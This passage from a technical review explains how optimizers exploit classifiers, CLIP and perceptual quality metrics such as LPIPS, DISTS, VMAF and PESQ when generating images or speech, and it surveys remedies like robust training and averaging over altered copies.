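x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε(x_t)) / √α_t

Here σ_t is the amount of noise at step t, and √α_t is the factor that scales down the original image. The frozen network scores x̂₀, and the gradient passes back to x_t through both that network and the diffusion model, which takes extra memory and time. Any differentiable network can be used, including one that recognizes faces or extracts sketches. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats classifier guidance as the special case in which the network is a classifier trained on noisy images.

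The estimate x̂₀ is an average of all the clean images that x_t might turn into. If a bird could still end up facing left or right, the average has two faint heads. Exact guidance would score each possible image and then average the results, whereas training-free guidance scores the average image.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, prove why this route is more exposed to adversarial gradients. Their theorem concerns a loss that never exceeds C in size, averaged over random noise of standard deviation σ. However jagged the original loss, moving the image by a distance d changes the averaged loss by at most

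d × C × √(2/π) / σ

With C = 1 and σ = 0.5, a move of length 0.1 changes the noise-averaged loss by at most 0.16. A classifier trained on noisy images roughly learns such an average, while an ordinary classifier has no comparable limit on its sensitivity. The limit is tightest early in sampling, when σ is large. At σ = 0.01, the limit for the same move is about 8, which is more than the whole range of the loss.

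The theorem gives an upper bound and does not measure how real networks behave, so Shen and colleagues also generated images with classifiers alone. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier produced something resembling the bird, but an ordinary ResNet-50 did not. They also used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model toward an "indigo bird", and the classifier's loss ended up low in both a successful run and a failed one.

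Shen and colleagues' remedy is to shift, resize, recolor or partly cover x̂₀ in several random ways at each step and average the gradients. With ten alterations, images guided by ResNet-50 showed the color and shape of the target. They then tested the full method, which also adapts the length of each guidance step, using one version of CLIP for guidance and a larger version to score the results. It scored 27.7, while the four earlier methods scored between 24.3 and 25.9. The two versions of CLIP may share weaknesses, so this is not a fully independent test. Shen and colleagues conclude that adversarial gradients cannot be eliminated without further training.

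#### Steadier gradients

Ordinary classifiers also give guidance that changes direction from step to step. In GradCheck, the ordinary classifier's gradients at successive steps were nearly perpendicular, as random directions would be. Vaeth and colleagues tried two fixes: scoring the predicted clean image, and smoothing the gradients with Adam, a standard optimizer that averages recent gradients and rescales them.

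Without either repair, 15.6 percent of the guided images counted as the target ball, and FID was 126.5. Clean-image prediction alone raised the share to 39.1 percent, while Adam alone left it at 15.6 percent. Using both raised it to 85.9 percent and lowered FID to 24.3. The same two repairs reduced the noise-trained classifier's share from 96.9 to 78.1 percent. Each result is based on only 64 images, far too few for a reliable FID.

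A larger study by some of the same researchers, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, found that a simple moving average works better than Adam:

v_new = 0.99 v_old + 0.01 g

The average starts at zero, so a constant gradient would have about 10 percent of its full effect after ten steps and 63 percent after a hundred. This weakens the guidance early on, when the predicted image is least reliable.

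With this average and clean-image prediction, the share of images counted as baseballs rose from 29.6 percent without guidance to 91.1 percent. FID against real baseball pictures fell from 155.2 to 18.5. On small portraits from the CelebA dataset, where the target was the label "female", FID against the target group reached 13.9, better than with a noise-trained classifier. These figures come from 50,176 images per setting.

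The success rates are less trustworthy than the FIDs because they were measured with the same classifier that guided the generation. On larger portraits, that classifier put more than 99 percent of the guided images in the target category, yet Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues describe the male faces as only slightly altered toward features it classifies as female. A held-out classifier or a few human raters would have shown how many faces had really changed.

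### Adversarial training

Averaging steadies a gradient after the fact. Adversarial training tries to give the classifier better gradients in the first place, by replacing the usual training objective with a contest between two optimizers:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, L is its loss on an image x with correct label y, and δ is a change to the pixels whose length is at most r. Length usually means the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The inner maximization finds the attack δ, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights θ.

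Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with *projected gradient descent*. They take a small step that raises the loss, shrink δ back to length r if it is longer, and repeat. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven steps and r = 3 on ImageNet. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 color image, a change of length 3 typically alters each value by about 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

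The effect on gradients is visible in a linear scorer, whose gradient with respect to its input is its weight vector. δ can change the score by at most r times the length of that vector, so training against the worst case penalizes every weight. The classifier can keep the weights that improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty, while the many tiny weights whose effects an attacker could add together tend to shrink.

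### Making images with one robust classifier

If the gradients of a robust classifier are meaningful, following them should produce a picture even without a generator. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with a robust ResNet-50. For each category, they sampled a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to real images of that category, then took 60 gradient steps to raise the category's score. This produced recognizable animals and objects, whereas the same kind of procedure on ordinary networks produces the noise that Alfarra and colleagues reported.

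These images had a better Inception Score than BigGAN, the best image generator of the time (259.0 against 233.1), but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer to other networks and produce the confident predictions that raise the Inception Score. So images can be recognizable to people and still have an inflated score. On CIFAR-10, even the Inception Score was worse than BigGAN's (7.5 against 9.22).

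The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, obtained it with *randomized smoothing*, which averages a classifier's outputs over many copies of an image with random noise added. Averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies was enough to produce objects from the target category, though often incoherently. One picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to give a single object, and less noise gave scattered fragments. Researchers call gradients that produce recognizable features *perceptually aligned*.

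### Guiding diffusion with a robust classifier

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, used a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model. They argued that a classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of what its gradients are like, citing a proof that the gradients can change arbitrarily while accuracy and training loss stay the same. They trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol's, because existing robust classifiers had not been trained on images with diffusion noise.

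For each training photograph, they added a random level of noise and then attacked the noisy image with up to seven steps of total length at most 0.5. The attack stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without early stopping, heavy noise and a full attack together would have overwhelmed the classifier at the start of training.

They then used each classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's labeled generator at 128×128 pixels, with the guidance scale that worked best for that classifier. The best scale was 1 for the robust classifier, which is the value that follows from Bayes' rule, and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

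| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The improvement in FID over ordinary guidance is small, and Ho and Salimans had already reached 2.43 without a classifier. But Kawar and colleagues also had people compare the images, which makes their study the most useful test of the adversarial objection. They showed raters 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same starting noise and category, and asked which image was more realistic and closer to the description. More raters favored the robust version in 61.5 percent of pairs and the ordinary version in 31.5 percent, with no preference in the rest.

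Counting pairs overstates the robust classifier's lead. Of the 5,018 individual answers, 40.4 percent favored the robust classifier, 32.4 percent favored the ordinary one, and the rest called the images equal. The robust version also had higher precision and lower recall, so part of its lead may come from producing clearer but less varied images. Raters comparing one pair at a time cannot see that loss of variety.

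Given the survey results, ordinary gradients probably push images partly toward patterns that people don't value. The survey included no unguided images, so it doesn't show how much of the earlier fall in FID, from 5.91 to 2.97, people could see. Kawar and colleagues make the stronger claim that robust gradients cannot be thought of as adversarial to the metrics. The inflated Inception Score that Santurkar and colleagues found is a good reason to doubt this.

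### Why robust gradients look meaningful

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the geometry of images. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or *manifold*, within the space of all possible pixel values. From a photograph of a dog, a few directions lead along the surface to other plausible photographs, such as one with different lighting or with the dog's head turned, but most lead off the surface toward static.

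Suppose someone adds a small random change u to an image. The classifier's output changes by about g · u, where g is the gradient. The part of g that points off the manifold, g_off, determines the response to off-manifold changes. Averaged over random noise, the share of the squared response due to those changes is

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If off-manifold noise does not affect a classifier's output, its gradient must therefore point along the manifold, and following that gradient changes the picture in ways that natural pictures vary. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that an ideal classifier's gradients would point only to changes in the parts of the image relevant to the category, such as the dog and not the lawn.

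Although robust training penalizes sensitivity equally in all directions, they argue that the off-manifold part should shrink first because a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell categories apart, while off-manifold sensitivity adds to the penalty without helping classification. They do not prove this for deep networks.

Their experiments fit the argument. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. As the strength rose, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. The gradients also came to resemble those of a diffusion model trained on the same images, as measured by an AlexNet-based perceptual distance. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold, accuracy and the resemblance all declined. The most robust scorer available is therefore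 unlikely to be the best one for guidance.

### Limits of robust classifiers

Robust classifiers are less accurate and take more computation to train. Santurkar and colleagues' robust ImageNet classifier was right 45 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for the versions of Inception-v3 that Barratt and Sharma tested. Running seven attack steps for every training step takes roughly eight times the computation, although early stopping saves some of it. A developer who guides a diffusion model also has to train the robust classifier on that model's noise.

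Researchers have measured the classifiers' resistance to the perturbations used in training, but guidance changes images far more. Santurkar and colleagues trained with perturbations of length up to 3 but let their image generation procedure move a distance of up to 40 from the starting image. Kawar and colleagues' limit of 0.5 amounts to less than one brightness step per pixel value, while sampling transforms the entire image. Experiments show that the gradients remain useful over such distances, but the training objective does not guarantee this.

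Adversarial training also doesn't prevent a classifier from relying on the wrong part of the scene. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, using a limit on the change to each pixel. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, so following its gradient did not turn zebras into horses. Small perturbations cannot remove a blue sky, so even a perfectly robust classifier can use it to identify horses in a set of photographs where the two tend to occur together.

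## CLIP similarity as a target for making images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches any piece of text, so it can steer an image toward descriptions outside a classifier's fixed list of categories. A user can type "a photo of a flaming dog" and have an optimizer search for an image that fits. Many early text-to-image tools worked this way, and their developers soon ran into adversarial solutions.

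CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained the networks together on 400 million images with captions, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training pulled each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and pushed it away from those of the other captions in the batch. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

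s(T, I) = f(T) · g(I) / ( ‖f(T)‖ ‖g(I)‖ )

Here f(T) is the text embedding and g(I) is the image embedding. The maximum score is 1, but *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a well-matched photograph and caption usually score about 0.3 or less. Image and text embeddings lie in somewhat separate regions, so an optimizer has room to score far above any real photograph.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

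In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) adjusted the pixels of an image to raise its CLIP similarity to a phrase describing a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge. Without safeguards, the result looked like pure noise.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared such noise with real photographs using both CLIP and a second network. For each of 100 photographs, they started from a nearly uniform gray image and optimized it for 500 steps to match the photograph's CLIP embedding. The resulting images had an average similarity to the original photographs of 0.99 under CLIP, but only 0.07 under DINO, an image network trained without captions.

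CLIP reduces the 150,528 values of a 224×224 color image to an embedding of a few hundred numbers, so a huge number of images share nearly the same embedding. Some of these images are recognizable pictures and others look like noise, but they all get nearly the same similarity score for a given prompt.

### Averaging over altered copies

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues made a popular remedy public in April 2021 and described it in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022). The method optimizes the latent of VQGAN, a pretrained image generator, over 400 steps. At each step, it takes many random crops of the current image, then flips, distorts and recolors them and adds noise. CLIP compares each crop with the prompt, and the gradient of the average loss is used to update the latent.

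The gradient from a single image is very noisy. Averaging the gradients from many altered copies of the image keeps the part that concerns its content and cancels much of the rest, because most of the alterations leave the content intact. Patches of unwanted texture remained, and a penalty on the squared values of the latent reduced them.

People rated from 1 to 5 how well the images matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the best of three rival systems averaged 3.3, although the rivals could submit the best of five images. The ratings did not include a version without altered copies, so they do not show how much averaging over the copies contributed.

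Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, tested the averaging more directly. They call the averaged score AugCLIP:

s_Aug(T, I) = E[ s(T, I′) ], with I′ drawn from π(·|I)

Here π is a random process that recolors, shifts or resizes the image I or blanks out part of it, and E is the average over the resulting copies I′. In practice, the optimizer averages a limited number of copies at each step. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a variant that uses less compute. It draws a new random alteration at each step, so the averaging happens over the course of the run.

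In their first case study, Liu and colleagues moved the pixels of a photograph slightly along the sign of the gradient. The photograph looked almost the same, but its CLIP score was much higher. The AugCLIP score resisted the same attack.

The second case study used BigGAN, which limited the optimizer to images that this generator can produce. The optimizer started from a picture of a dog, with the prompt "A photo of a cat". Maximizing the CLIP score changed the picture's colors slightly, but it still showed a dog. Maximizing AugCLIP soon turned the dog into a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so it could not be used to tell which one had worked.

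Liu and colleagues argue that a successful perturbation of AugCLIP has to fool CLIP on most of the altered copies at once, which is much harder than fooling it on one image. An image that actually shows a cat easily scores well across the copies, because it still looks like a cat after a shift or a change of color.

### When the copies are too alike

How much harder the task becomes depends on how differently CLIP responds to the copies. Suppose there are N copies, and the gradient of each copy's score with respect to the original image has length G. Let ρ be the cosine between any two of these gradients. For a small change of length r, the largest possible rise in the average score is then about

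r G √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/N )

With 32 copies and unrelated gradients (ρ = 0), the best perturbation is only 18 percent as effective as it would be against a single image. If the gradients are nearly parallel (ρ = 0.9), it is 95 percent as effective, and adding more copies barely weakens it. Even with unlimited copies, ρ has to fall to 0.25 before the perturbation loses half its effectiveness.

The kind of alteration therefore matters more than the number of copies. For a linear scorer, averaging over shifts blurs the gradient, which removes fine patterns but leaves broad ones. Adding random noise to the pixels would not change a linear scorer's gradient, so noise can help only to the extent that CLIP is non-linear. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's Cambridge pictures are consistent with this. With noise alone, the image still looked like static, with a glimpse of structure. When they added random shifts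 as well, the shapes of buildings appeared, but they did not show shifts without noise.

*Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models* (Lee and Chang, 2022) compared kinds of image alteration in a harder setting, optimizing a three-dimensional grid of colored cells so that CLIP would match views of it to a text. Random backgrounds, random changes of perspective, and a mixture of recoloring, shifting and blanking out had distinct effects, and combining all three made the objects more coherent. Larger CLIP models were also prone to adversarial results, but adding a second CLIP model as a scorer helped prevent them.

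Alterations can also make optimization fail. When Lee and Chang used altered copies without an extra term that encouraged matter to form near the center, their grid stayed empty because the gradients were close to zero. They suspect that the alterations made the score more discontinuous, whereas Liu and colleagues expected averaging to make it smoother. Both may be right, since an average over a few copies can still be uneven.

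*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles of altered copies as a defense for classifiers. The ensembles were less robust than expected against attacks that accounted for them. An optimizer that maximizes AugCLIP is in the same position as such an attacker, because its gradients pass through the alterations.

Separately trained networks can also be too alike for averaging to block attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan averaged ten classifiers of the same design, and attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps reduced the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about zero.

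Averaging can still work for making images, because meaningful changes only have to raise the score faster than meaningless ones do. Reducing the effect of meaningless changes on the score may be enough for this, whereas a security defense has to withstand the worst perturbation anyone can find.

### Images as a sum of resolutions

Another approach leaves CLIP alone and changes how the optimizer builds the image. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write the image as

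I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Each P_r is a picture of r by r pixels, with r from 1 to 224. The program enlarges all of them to 224 by 224 pixels and adds them up. A tanh function keeps the sum within the valid brightness range. Gradient ascent then adjusts all the pictures at once. Fort and Whitaker used 100 steps, three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image per step, with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels.

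The results are recognizable landscapes, buildings and objects, made without a generator. Their balance of coarse and fine detail also resembles that of photographs, in which power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency.

The sum changes which images are easy to reach, but it excludes none, because the finest layer alone could produce the same noise as before. Suppose one value in the 4 by 4 layer fills a block of 56 by 56 pixels. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of all 3,136 pixels in the block. If those gradients are equal, each step moves the block 3,136 times as far through this layer as through the finest one. Broad shapes therefore form quickly, while fine patterns that need a different change at every pixel develop slowly. This is only a partial explanation, and Fort and Whitaker say a complete theory is lacking.

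Both the sum of layers and the altered copies are necessary. In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, optimizing plain pixels produced adversarial patterns, and using altered copies with three CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers made the picture coherent. Using three models instead of one helped only slightly, perhaps because all three had the same architecture. Some other CLIP models made poor pictures for no obvious reason. The evidence is mainly example images, with no human ratings. Some prompts also included a term to stop the optimizer from writing words into the picture.

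The method also works with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimized images against seven of them, using layers, noise and small shifts. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly named the subject in all eight images tested. Earlier, Santurkar and colleagues had needed a robust classifier to make recognizable objects, and Shen and colleagues could not get a bird from an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier's weights evidently contain enough information to draw its categories, but optimizing pixels individually does not extract it.

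Whether optimization produces noise or pictures depends on both the scorer and the *search space*, meaning which images the optimizer can reach and how easily. Limiting the search space to natural-looking images is not enough by itself, since the dog in BigGAN's latent space stayed a dog until Liu and colleagues also changed the score.

Recognizable pictures do not prove that a scorer is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained classifiers to look at several resolutions at once, and attacks on these classifiers changed the images in ways that people could interpret. Under a standard set of attacks, the best version kept about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and about 78 percent with a little of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defense is not highly robust. The standard attacks had failed because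 the defense hid useful gradients from them, a problem known as gradient masking. Fort and Whitaker cite a later note by Fort on implementation errors in recent attacks of this kind, so it is disputed how much robustness remains.

### Adversarially trained CLIP

Croce and colleagues changed the scorer instead. They made CLIP's image encoder robust by adversarial training on ImageNet, in one version with the objective

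min over φ of E[ max over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖² ]

Here φ_orig is the original image encoder, φ is the encoder being trained, x is a photograph, and δ changes each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps. The new encoder learns to give the attacked photograph, x + δ, the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean one. It therefore stays compatible with CLIP's text encoder and can score images against any prompt.

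The robust model was less accurate at classifying images but agreed better with people about which of two pictures is more similar to a third. For one architecture, agreement rose from 87.2 to 90.6 percent, and from zero to 74.3 percent under attack.

Croce and colleagues then generated images from text. With a single image per step, ordinary CLIP produced mostly noise, while robust CLIP produced recognizable features of the subject. With 32 altered copies of the image per step, ordinary CLIP also produced interpretable images, but robust CLIP's were clearer and had less noise in the fine detail. This comparison is based on looking at example images.

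Ganz and Elad (2023) report numbers for a similar comparison in *CLIPAG*. They used CLIPDraw, a program that draws by adjusting smooth curves, to produce one drawing for each of 100 prompts. They then tested whether two other CLIP models could pick the correct prompt for each drawing from all 100, where guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time.

| Scorer used for drawing | Altered copies | Correct prompt (ConvNeXt judge) | Correct prompt (ViT-H/14 judge) |
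|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| Robust CLIP | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Robust CLIP | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without altered copies, even other CLIP models could barely recognize the drawings made with ordinary CLIP. Averaging helped more than adversarial training by both judges' scores. Those scores differ on how much combining the two adds, and with only 100 drawings the difference between 70 and 72 percent could easily be chance. Ganz and Elad trained their model against weak perturbations, half as large as those Santurkar and colleagues used, so stronger adversarial training might have helped more.

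Even with both defenses, a higher CLIP score does not always mean more realistic images. Ganz and Elad used robust CLIP and altered copies to make 30,000 images for ordinary photo captions by optimizing the pixels directly. The images had a higher CLIP score than those of CogView, a large text-to-image generator (34.7 against 33.2, with scores multiplied by 100), but a much worse FID (42.3 against 27.1). Ganz and Elad suggest that the optimizer tends to produce colorful, artistic images that do not resemble the photographs used for comparison.

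Robust CLIP still overrates images optimized against it. When Croce and colleagues repeated their reconstruction of photographs with the robust encoder, its similarity score between the reconstructions and the originals rounded to 1.00. The similarity measured with DINO was 0.43, far above the 0.07 for ordinary CLIP's reconstructions but well below 1.00.

### A grayscale test for inflated scores

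Ordinary CLIP remains easy to exploit. In tests on ImageNet categories, Chen and colleagues raised its score by an average of 27.3 percent and reported that the images kept their visual quality. They found that the gain depends heavily on color. Converting the optimized images to grayscale cut their scores by an average of 63.2 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the original photographs.

Their detector scores each image in color and in grayscale. It flags an image that scores high in color if the drop in grayscale exceeds two thresholds, one absolute and one relative to the color score. It was 91 percent accurate on photographs from 25 categories and their optimized versions. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying the distribution of the scores, so the detector may be less accurate on new images. They caution that other ways of inflating the score could be harder to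 detect, especially ones that raise it only slightly.

An optimizer might also evade the test by including grayscale copies in its average. Chen and colleagues argue that this would limit how much it could raise the score, because the color changes that raise the score most also cause the largest drop when the image is converted to grayscale. They report no experiment with such an optimizer.

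## Quality metrics for compressed pictures and telephone speech

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, but engineers who compress pictures and video or remove noise from speech have metrics designed to judge quality and checked against human ratings. Many of these are *full-reference* metrics, which compare an altered picture or recording with its original. That should make them safer to optimize, since an exact copy ought to score best, but an optimizer usually can't produce one. A compressed file is too small to hold an exact copy, and a noisy recording has lost some of the original sound. The highest-scoring output the optimizer can produce may then be one that people don't like.

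Two older metrics are useful for comparison. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. Both match human ratings less closely than newer metrics do.

### What the metrics compute

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) to judge which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. It runs each patch through a frozen image classifier, such as AlexNet or VGG, and compares the features in several layers. In slightly different notation, the survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula as

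d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{i,j} ‖ w_l ⊙ ( F^l_ij(x) − F^l_ij(x₀) ) ‖²

Layer l has H_l × W_l positions. F^l_ij(x) is the normalized list of features at position (i, j), w_l holds one weight for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. LPIPS squares the weighted differences, averages them over positions and adds the averages from all layers. Lower scores are better, and identical patches score zero.

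The weights come from a dataset of 484,000 human judgments. For each judgment, a person saw an original patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original in about three seconds. Even without these weights, features from trained classifiers matched human judgments much better than SSIM did, and much better than features from an untrained network.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) to handle texture. Two photographs of the same lawn look alike, but their blades of grass do not line up. LPIPS and seven other metrics rated a JPEG-damaged picture of grass above a fresh sample of the same grass, and people disagreed. DISTS therefore compares each of VGG's feature maps (the values of one feature across the whole image) in two ways:

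l = (2 μ_x μ_y + c₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)

s = (2 σ_xy + c₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)

The texture term l compares the averages μ of the two maps. The structure term s uses their variances σ² and covariance σ_xy to measure whether high and low values fall in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) defines the final score as 1 minus a weighted sum of all these terms. Ding and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings and to give low distances between crops of the same texture.

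VGG discards information, so different pictures can have nearly the same features. Because DISTS also includes the picture itself as a set of feature maps, only an exact copy scores zero. Ding and colleagues tested the effect by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to minimize the LPIPS or DISTS distance from a photograph. Optimizing with LPIPS recovered most of the photograph but left visible artifacts, while optimizing with DISTS recovered it completely.

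The other two metrics, VMAF and PESQ, are engineered models of perception, not single neural networks. Netflix and the University of Southern California developed VMAF (video multi-method assessment fusion) to judge video quality. According to *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova et al., 2019), hand-designed formulas measure how much visual information survives in each frame, how much detail is missing and how much neighboring frames differ. A regression fitted to human ratings then combines these measurements into a score, which is about 100 for a perfect copy.

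PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) measures the quality of speech sent over telephone networks. The International Telecommunication Union made it a standard in 2001. It predicts the average rating that listeners would give a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. The calculation first matches the loudness and timing of the recording to those of the clean original. It then converts both into a representation modeled on human hearing, adds up their differences across time and frequency, and maps the total to the rating scale. The union has since withdrawn PESQ in favor of its successor, POLQA, but researchers working on speech noise removal still rely on PESQ.

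### Raising VMAF with ordinary filters

Histogram equalization, which increases contrast by spreading out the brightness values, can inflate VMAF without a neural network. When Zvezdakova and colleagues applied it to a time-lapse video of a bay before compression, the compressed video's VMAF rose from 68 to 74, while its SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86.

*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) searched more widely. It applied standard filters to 618 videos and used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, to find the settings that raised VMAF most. Histogram equalization on small regions raised the score by a median of 50.2 percent and a maximum of 218.8 percent. The baseline was the original video compared with itself, so the filtered videos scored higher than a perfect copy, which a full-reference metric should prevent. In most cases where the score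 rose by more than 50, visible quality fell.

Smaller increases in VMAF were less harmful. In a test with 114 viewers and six videos, people preferred the original in 58.3 percent of direct comparisons, although the filters had raised VMAF by 46 percent on average. Viewers ranked a tone-adjusting filter highest, probably because some people like a more vivid picture. VMAF's higher scores for enhanced video are therefore partly justified, but they can't measure how well a compression program preserves the original.

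Netflix responded with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), a version meant to exclude such improvements from comparisons of compression programs. Siniukov and colleagues raised this score too, by 5.93 percent on average and by up to 23.6 percent, using brightness correction and sharpening together. Viewers had ranked that combination worst of all the versions they saw.

Developers of compression software have a reason to use such tricks, since buyers compare products by these scores. The makers of libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, added an option that tunes for VMAF. According to Siniukov and colleagues, the option's preprocessing reduced the amount of data by 37.9 percent at the same VMAF score.

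### A small network in front of JPEG

The filters had to be tuned to each video. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) instead trained a single network to raise a metric's score for any picture. The network has only 32,707 weights. It alters a picture just before JPEG compression, and the metric compares the compressed result with the unaltered picture.

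Gradients cannot pass through ordinary JPEG because it rounds numbers. Siniukov and colleagues therefore trained their networks on 11,000 images with a differentiable imitation of JPEG, and tested them with real JPEG. They trained separate networks against LPIPS, DISTS and two hand-designed metrics: VIF (visual information fidelity), which is also an ingredient of VMAF, and HaarPSI, which compares patterns of local contrast.

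They then recruited 531 people to compare pairs of pictures and choose the better one in each. One picture was compressed normally, and the network had altered the other before compression.

| Metric under attack | Average gain with real JPEG | Altered image preferred by the metric | Altered image preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 18.9% | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 20.4% | 76.3% | 1.3% |
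| DISTS | 6.3% | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 2.0% | 57.5% | 17.9% |

The result for VIF is the most extreme, since it rated the altered image better in about three-quarters of cases and people almost never did. LPIPS preferred altered images most often, but people also chose the images altered for LPIPS nearly a third of the time. Siniukov and colleagues used only a selection of image pairs, so the exact percentages might change with other pictures.

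DISTS had passed the recovery test, yet a network with so few weights could still exploit it. In the recovery test, the optimizer could set every pixel and so reproduce the original photograph. Low-quality JPEG compression made that impossible for the network, which had to choose among damaged pictures, and DISTS ranked some of these wrongly.

PSNR and SSIM exposed the hacks best, because their scores fell when the target metric's score rose. DISTS did not expose the attack on LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures. A developer who used DISTS as the held-out metric for a generator trained on LPIPS could therefore miss the problem. Siniukov and colleagues consider PSNR and SSIM too poorly correlated with human ratings to replace the newer metrics, but running them as a check for hacking takes little compute. This check might miss a network trained to raise all the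 metrics at once.

#### Invisible changes

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how easily tiny changes can reverse a metric's ranking. They took 12,227 sets of three patches, an original and two distorted versions, for which all the human raters had agreed on which version was closer to the original. They perturbed that closer version until the metric rated the other one closer, changing no pixel value by more than about 4 of 255 brightness steps.

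Of the judgments on which a metric had at first agreed with people, this attack reversed 78 percent for LPIPS with AlexNet, 88 percent for LPIPS with VGG, 54 percent for SSIM and 21 percent for DISTS. These attacks make a good picture score badly, whereas a reward hack makes a bad picture score well. But an optimizer can follow the same gradient in either direction, so a metric that is very sensitive to these attacks is likely to be sensitive to reward hacking too.

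The attacks also carried over to other metrics. Ghildyal and Liu selected patches that had fooled LPIPS with AlexNet after slight warping, then added further pixel changes computed on the same metric. The strongest version reversed 43 percent of the previously correct judgments of LPIPS with VGG. The figure was 33 percent for both DISTS and E-LPIPS, an ensemble that averages LPIPS over randomly altered copies of the pictures.

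### The PESQetarian

In speech enhancement, the generator is a network that receives a noisy recording and tries to output the clean voice. In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained such a network to maximize only PESQ. The original PESQ has steps that block gradients, so they used torch-pesq, a differentiable version that matches loudness slightly differently and skips time alignment.

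The network has about 30 million weights. De Oliveira and colleagues trained it on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of voices mixed with noise. For comparison, they also trained the same network to minimize the squared difference from the clean recording. In each case they kept the version with the highest PESQ on separate validation voices.

| Measure | Noisy input | Trained on squared error | Trained on PESQ |
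|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| SI-SDR (decibels) | 8.4 | 18.8 | −19.8 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| ESTOI | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Word error rate | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

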